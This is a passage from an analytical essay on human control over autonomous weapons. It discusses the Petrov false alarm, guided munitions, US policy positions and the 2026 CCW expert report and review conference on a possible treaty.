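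The same point matters for political power. Suppose a president in an invented country wants troops to fire on a peaceful protest. Soldiers would open fire in 50 of 100 such cases if ordered to, and in 5 of 100 without an order, out of panic or anger. Armed machines would fire in 99 of 100 cases with the order and in 1 of 100 without it. By the greenhouse measure, replacing the soldiers with machines raises the president's control from 45 points to 98. The soldiers lose their control, because their willingness to fire no longer matters. Anyone who measured human control without asking whose it was would count this as an improvement.

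Soldiers can limit a ruler by refusing orders, because the ruler needs many people to cooperate and can replace or threaten one officer more easily than a whole army. Engineers could program automated weapons to reject unlawful orders, which might work well against a rogue lieutenant but would work less well against a president who can appoint the people in charge of the software. The danger is greatest at home, where the rules on force are stricter than in war. Human Rights Watch points out that human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

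The best reply is that soldiers disobey good orders as well as bad ones, and some kill without any order. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering 17 civilians. In the invented country, the machines would reduce unordered shootings from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. A government that never gave unlawful orders would have good reason to prefer the machines.

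Leveringhaus concedes that older technology has already made it harder to revise a decision to kill, though a bomber pilot must still decide whether to press the button. He also accepts that losing human agency could be worth it if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, and places the burden of proof on their defenders. A large reduction in deaths could meet that burden in a war between two law-abiding armies. The burden is much harder to meet for a weapon that a government could turn on its own population, because past results under lawful orders don't show what would happen under unlawful ones.

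### Stanislav Petrov's decision

People who want humans to keep such decisions often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre for early-warning satellites when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov called headquarters and correctly reported a malfunction. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

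In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. The operators who watched for missiles by other means had seen none, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that he also thought a real American attack would involve many more missiles, and knew that the system was new and unproven. Evidence wasn't his only reason, since he told TIME that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war.

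#### Did he prevent a war?

The BBC says that Petrov breached his instructions by deciding not to pass on the alarm, and that the protocol was to retaliate. But according to Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, the computer appears to have sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Several higher command centres would have evaluated the alarm. Even if all of them had believed it, the leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig calls a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely".

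Podvig's account is more convincing because it is based on how the whole system worked, although he notes that the surviving records are incomplete. Petrov still made a good decision, and he couldn't have known what his superiors would do.

#### What the case is evidence of

Petrov reported that a machine was wrong; he didn't refuse an order to kill. No Soviet leader wanted to start a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, so his report, if it made any difference, increased the leaders' control over the outcome they cared about. The case is therefore better evidence for a human check on errors than for the argument that subordinates protect people from their rulers.

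Petrov's case, like the shout that stopped a Patriot crew from firing, is a single success. He is famous because he was right to dismiss the warning, and he would not be admired if the attack had been real. The case also doesn't show what another officer would have done. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack.

Another incident Podvig describes gives some reason to doubt this. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake, even though obeying would only have raised their readiness, far short of a launch. People also cause false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site ran the system in training mode to show it off to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated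 attack from China reached the General Staff as a real alarm, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

Podvig thinks the warning system's poor reputation helped, because operators expected false alarms. This makes Petrov an awkward example for the weapon imagined here. If the satellites had worked perfectly for 20 years, he would have had much less reason to doubt them.

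Petrov's unwillingness to start a war is more relevant. When the evidence was evenly balanced, he gave weight to the consequences of being wrong. Designers can build similar caution into a machine by raising the threshold at which it reports an attack. But they have to think of this beforehand, and whoever sets the threshold decides how much deaths on the other side count. Soviet leaders were also reluctant to leave retaliation to a machine. In the 1980s, planners discussed having a reserve command post launch automatically under certain conditions, but the idea got too little support and the system never operated that way.

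### Results depend on who sets the aim

If the Soviet Union had retaliated by mistake, the people who adopted and enforced a doctrine of nuclear retaliation would have been to blame, not Petrov or the satellites, according to the Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine*. If the missiles had worked perfectly, they would have hit the cities they were aimed at, and a record of hits and misses would have shown excellent control over the outcome.

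Less extreme records have the same weakness. Suppose an army reports that 98% of the people its drones killed were enemy fighters, but counts every man of military age in the area as a fighter. The figure measures how closely the drones followed the army's definition. The families of the dead might apply another definition and get 60%. Better software would make the drones follow the army's definition more closely without making that definition more accurate.

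A weapon that kills fewer civilians per attack can also kill more in total if it is used more often. If a new weapon cuts the average number of civilians killed per mission from two to one, but the government orders 30 missions instead of 10, the total rises from 20 to 30. Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons could encourage small, covert operations that get little public scrutiny. He is more cautious about the claim that they would cause more wars, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the weapons, and he adds that some additional wars might be just.

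A defender of control over outcomes can accept all of these objections. Control is an ability, and people can use an ability badly. A skilled poisoner has more control over the result than a clumsy one. Putting a human back in the loop doesn't reliably correct a bad goal, because crews have carried out plenty of bad orders by hand. Parliaments, courts and journalists are better placed to question a goal than an operator who has a minute to approve a strike. The objections show that control over outcomes isn't enough to justify a weapon, but they don't show that it isn't control.

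### Should human involvement be a separate requirement?

If reasons for human involvement such as dignity, public conscience or the danger of making war easier aren't about control, it may be clearer to stop using that word for them. The 2018 post on the ICRC blog proposed a separate rule on the minimum level of human involvement, in case such reasons prove persuasive.

A single minimum level would be difficult to set, because each reason calls for a different kind of involvement.

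| Reason for involving a person | What the person must be able to do | Would a more accurate weapon remove the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Notice something that the machine has missed | Largely |
| Dignity | Consider the people whom the attack would kill | No |
| Refusal | Stop an attack that the commander wants | No |
| Bad aims | Question the aim from outside the chain of command | No |

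An operator who approves 200 targets an hour satisfies none of these requirements. Perišić (2025) asks whether human supervision would resolve the problem of dignity, and supervision of this kind clearly wouldn't. A rule based on refusal would require several people with the power to stop an attack, and some protection for those who used that power. A rule based on dignity would matter most for weapons that target people and would hardly affect a gun that shoots down missiles.

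#### What each side would gain and lose

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners rely on the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, partly because it is less open to "technological fixes". An argument based on harm to civilians suggests that autonomous weapons are acceptable if they kill only soldiers, and it becomes weaker as the software improves.

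They would also lose some useful vagueness. The ICRC notes that states generally accept the need for some human control but haven't always made clear whether their reasons are legal, ethical or military. With a separate rule, states would have to give their reasons, and some might then withdraw their support. The rule would also have a less secure legal basis. Commanders already have a legal duty to check their targets, whereas the ethical argument relies on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people in cases treaties don't cover, by appeal to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether violating the clause can make a weapon unlawful or whether the clause is only an ethical guide.

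Defenders of autonomous weapons would gain a fairer test of control. They could use trials and records to show that a weapon does what its commander intends within the law, and nobody could reject that evidence just because no human approved each shot. But they could no longer answer every objection by promising greater accuracy, since a weapon could pass the test and still be illegal to use because nobody had considered the people it killed.

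The ICRC's ethics report treats control over actions and control over outcomes together. It defines meaningful control, from an ethical point of view, as whatever preserves human agency and moral responsibility in decisions to use force. There is a practical case for this, since many of the same measures serve both purposes. For example, limiting a weapon to ten minutes of operation at one road junction makes it more predictable, and also makes it more likely that somebody has thought about the people there.

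The purposes conflict when a measure improves the results but removes the person. If a government can show that its weapon kills fewer civilians without human approval, a rule that requires only "meaningful human control" lets both supporters and opponents of removing the approval step claim that the rule supports them. A rule that names human involvement as a separate requirement would settle whether the government may remove that step. It could also say who must be involved, since a person whom the commander appoints and can dismiss for hesitating offers little protection against the commander.

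## How governments use the distinction in treaty talks

States have not agreed whether a person must decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon or need only ensure the right result. They have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a proposal. In these talks, the United States has argued in some detail for control over outcomes, although it objects to the phrase "human control".

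### Intention, judgement and control

In a working paper for the talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the United States (2018) argued that the key issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It wanted to reduce "unintended engagements", the Pentagon's term for force that damages people or things the operators did not mean to attack. The term includes accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops, and more collateral damage than the law allows or the commander would accept.

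An attack on an authorised target can still be unintended if the situation has changed since the authorisation, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, therefore requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or to stop or ask for further instructions. This partly answers the objection that limits set before release can't reflect later events. But a time limit only restricts how long the weapon can act on old information. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes into an hour's mission and nobody can reach the weapon, any attack in the remaining 50 minutes will be unintended.

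The United States also separated human *judgement* over the use of force from human *control* over the weapon. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but use almost no judgement if they press a button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike. Automating basic tasks might improve judgement by giving the operator time to understand the wider situation. A machine that takes control away from people may also carry out their intentions better, as the Air Force's collision avoidance system does.

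Roff and Moyes say a person who presses a button in this way has no real control, whereas the United States says the person has control but not judgement. They differ more over the remedy. Roff and Moyes want a human judgement in each attack, while the United States wants an "appropriate" level of judgement, which can vary between weapons, places and even the functions of a single weapon. A missile defence such as the Phalanx may need less human participation.

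The American paper uses "control" in two senses. The United States opposed "human control" as a standard because people interpret the term in conflicting ways, and because control is a means of complying with the law and not "an end in itself". It then claimed that autonomous functions can enhance "human control over the use of force". These positions are consistent if the first is about control over actions and the second about control over outcomes. But then the objection to control over actions is no reason to reject a rule that requires control over outcomes.

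The United States also objected that technology might soon make any new international standard obsolete. That is a fair objection to a rule that specifies particular sensors or levels of supervision, but a weaker one to a rule about results, because a requirement to hit only what the commander lawfully meant to hit would apply to any technology.

The United States took the Patriot shootings as evidence that operator error often causes such failures, and that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent them. This reading is also open to question. Better training would surely have helped, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its training and had almost no information except what the machine gave it.

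### Four guided weapons

To show that autonomy can increase control, the United States cited four weapons:

- The **Hellfire** is a missile that helicopters and drones carry. It usually follows a laser spot that somebody keeps on the target.
- The **Javelin** is a portable anti-tank missile. The gunner locks it onto a vehicle before firing, and it then follows the vehicle by itself.
- The **High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile**, or HARM, flies towards the signals that an enemy radar gives off.
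- The **SMArt 155** is an artillery shell that releases two smaller munitions above an area. They search the ground for armoured vehicles as they descend, and fire at what they find.

All four improve the user's control over some result, but not the same result.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon chooses | Result the user controls better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire | A particular target | Its path | Hitting that target |
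| Javelin | A particular vehicle | Its path | Hitting that vehicle, while the gunner takes cover |
| HARM | A type of radar and an area, or sometimes a particular radar | Which matching radar to attack, if nobody has chosen one | Hitting a radar of that type |
| SMArt 155 | An area and a time | Which armoured vehicle to attack | Hitting some armoured vehicle in the area |

In Himmelreich's terms, the Hellfire and the Javelin give their users more control over a particular outcome, while the SMArt 155 gives its users more control over the less specific outcome of hitting some vehicle of the right type.

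The United States did not treat this difference as important. It said that people need not hand any decision to the machine when a projectile "selects" a target that somebody has identified or programmed into it. That is true of the Javelin, but people who fire the SMArt 155 decide what type of object to attack and may not know which vehicle it will hit or how many vehicles are there. In the same paper, the United States said that its directive deliberately permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting, so it seems to accept that the machine decides something.

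Critics answer that when a person chooses the target, a homing missile only carries out that choice more accurately, so its success doesn't show that people gain control when the weapon selects the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on a similar distinction when they object to a Brimstone missile that searches for its own targets.

A hypothetical example shows what each side gets right. Five enemy tanks are in a field, and the crew of one is trying to surrender. A salvo of either kind of shell hits at most one tank and is equally likely to hit any of the five. A gunner with an aimed missile can see which crew is surrendering and chooses another tank.

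| Invented case | Hits some tank | Hits the surrendering crew |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shells | 20 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
| Shells that seek tanks | 80 in 100 | 16 in 100 |
| Missile aimed by a gunner | 80 in 100 | 0 in 100 |

By the greenhouse measure, the tank-seeking shells raise the user's control over hitting a tank from 20 points to 80. They also make a salvo four times as likely to hit the surrendering crew, because their sensors can distinguish a tank from empty ground but not a surrendering crew from a fighting one. As a weapon gets better at finding objects of a certain type, it matters more whether all of them are proper targets.

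The United States could reply that gunners with ordinary shells would keep firing until they hit a tank. That would take five salvos on average, compared with 1.25 for the tank-seeking shells, and four of the five would land on whatever else was in the field. With either kind of shell, the tank they hit would be the wrong one in a fifth of cases. This is a good defence of the SMArt 155 against ordinary artillery, but it doesn't show that the shell gives people as much control as an aimed missile. Whether the shell increases control depends on which weapon the army would otherwise have used, and the American paper compares its examples only with weapons that lack "such programming and sensors".

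### The American position since 2018

The United States later drew the critics' distinction itself. In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a response to eleven principles that states had endorsed for the talks, it listed three uses of autonomous functions:

1. to strike a specific target or group of targets that a person intends to strike;
2. to help a person decide what to strike; and
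3. to select and attack specific targets that the person did not know of when activating the weapon.

The Hellfire and the Javelin belong to the first use, while the SMArt 155 can belong to the third. In its proposed conclusion about the first use, the United States said that autonomous functions can carry out a person's intent "more accurately and reliably", but in its proposed conclusion about the third, it argued only that such weapons can be lawful.

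It also set out conditions for the third use. A commander could use the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters, or could intend to attack any military "potential targets", such as incoming projectiles, if the weapon was reliable enough to direct its force at them. The commander would have to consider which civilians were likely to be in the area during the mission, which the commander in the harvest example got wrong. Feasible precautions might include warnings, monitoring the weapon, or a self-destruct mechanism.

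The phrase "potential targets" makes a test based on intention much easier to pass. If a commander intends to attack any enemy radar that a weapon finds, every enemy radar it hits is an intended target, even one that nobody suspected was there. A government could reduce its unintended engagements just by having commanders form broader intentions. To be a useful measure of control, the test needs a limit on how broad the intention can be. Campaigners try to set one by calling for a separate decision for each attack.

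By 2024 the United States gave more weight to the difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons. Its submission to the UN Secretary-General said that autonomous weapons are "fundamentally different from other weapons" because people can rely on them to select and engage targets. The United States still repeated its 2018 argument about judgement and control almost word for word, and said that its policies do not use terms like "meaningful human control".

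The submission also described draft articles that the United States had proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Under these articles, people who rely on an autonomous function must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on how well they expect the function to perform, how urgent the situation is and what alternatives they have. In the example of the five tanks, gunners whose only alternative is ordinary shells can justify using the tank-seeking shells more easily than gunners who could have fired an aimed missile.

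Directive 3000.09 has changed less than the arguments for it. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and published a new version in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and neither generally requires a human decision in each attack. In July 2026 Tan was still arguing against overhauling the directive's definitions, which suggests that the Pentagon had kept them until then.

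### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

In 2023 the group of government experts that conducts the CCW talks agreed that control over weapon systems is needed to comply with the law of war. The United States accepted this, but wrote in its 2024 submission that software and autonomous functions can provide that control. States could therefore agree that control is needed without agreeing that a person must exercise it.

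From 2024 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as the talks went on. The November 2024 version described human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegates were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025.

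The new phrase combines the campaigners' word "control" with the Pentagon's "judgment", and its adjective, "context-appropriate", is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate". Dropping "meaningful" matters little, since Article 36 had always treated that word as a placeholder. But "context-appropriate" makes the level of control depend on the circumstances and, unlike Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, doesn't suggest a minimum or a default.

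The wording seems to have changed again before the group finished its work in September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, Turkey's delegate refers to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. In that order, "human" need not apply to "control", which would suit the American view that software can provide control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few would dispute the second point, but the first matters more because a phrase that adds nothing to existing law can't settle a disagreement about what that law requires.

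At a preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with the law and said that each state should decide what form it takes. Russia accepts the phrase "human control" and the United States rejects it, yet both oppose a treaty. A government's support for "human control" is therefore poor evidence of which rules it would agree to.

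### Effects and human decisions in the text

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The table combines elements from the chair's summary of that report with clauses from an earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. It sorts them by whether they mainly concern a weapon's effects or people's decisions.

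| Provision | Where it appears | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| States do not acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except a minimum number for training and countermeasures | December 2025 draft | Effects |
| Nobody directs the weapons at civilians | December 2025 draft | Human decisions |
| Users follow the rules on distinguishing targets, proportionate harm and precautions | December 2025 draft | Both |
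| Judgement and control ensure compliance with the law | Both texts | Human decisions |
| People can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances | September 2026 report | Effects, and what people know about them |
| People remain responsible and accountable | September 2026 report | Human decisions |

The text is weakest on how well the weapons must perform. A weapon is *predictable* if people can tell beforehand what it will do, and *reliable* if it does this consistently. It is *traceable* if investigators can find out afterwards which decisions led to a result, and *explainable* if people can find out why it acted as it did. Predictability and reliability matter most for control over outcomes. Traceability helps mainly with responsibility, and explainability can help with both control over outcomes and responsibility.

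Early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. At least some of that language must have returned, because American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed it in September. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that they revised the text intensively during the last 15 hours of negotiations and deleted the requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Austria's delegate partly supported this account at the preparatory meeting, saying that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, but did not name the delegations.

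The requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected effects doesn't replace the deleted requirement. A gardener may know that a motor jams on 40 nights in 100, which helps the gardener decide whether to use it but doesn't make it jam less often.

If the press report is correct, the United States opposed an international rule that resembles its own policy. In 2018 it said that a key theme of Directive 3000.09 was ensuring that weapons "function as anticipated", through realistic testing, training and clear displays. It also cited a Pentagon research project on AI systems that could explain their reasoning and convey how they would behave in future. The United States may have objected only to making reliability an international obligation. But the deletion weakens its case for judging weapons by whether they carry out their commanders' intentions, because other states would need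 an agreed standard of performance to judge them that way.

States also disagreed about how much the report had achieved. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", while Austria said it fell well below expectations. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, thought the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis of how the report describes the weapons, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", a question that applies equally to the report's language on control.

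### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what the expert group would do next. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

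On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". There were 163 countries in favour, nine abstentions, and five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The vote showed wide support for negotiations, but an "instrument" need not be legally binding, so some of the 163 may not have wanted a treaty.

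The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made a narrower count midway through the conference and published it as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes the 98 as states that support negotiating a binding instrument or are open to it, so some may not have committed themselves. Under the consensus rule, even a majority that size can't adopt a mandate if one state objects.

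The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. It was due to end on Friday but continued into Saturday morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate changed.

| Stage | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
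| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

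The states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but Jurist also attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

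Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". This is partly right, because the group must now try to produce an instrument. Its previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in the report of a later meeting, United Nations, 2025). But the new mandate does not say what the instrument should contain, and any state can still block both the text and its legal form. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) seems to describe the result more accurately.

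After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The ICRC (2026) had made more specific proposals in a working paper that August, which asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature.

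These limits would settle several disputed cases without a definition of control. A Phalanx could still shoot down missiles, and a HARM could still attack a military radar. A weapon that searched for individual soldiers would be illegal however accurate it was. The SMArt 155 shell is harder to classify, because a tank is military by nature but has people inside. If the ban on targeting people directly does not cover the tank's crew, the shell could remain in use without anyone approving each target. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow that.
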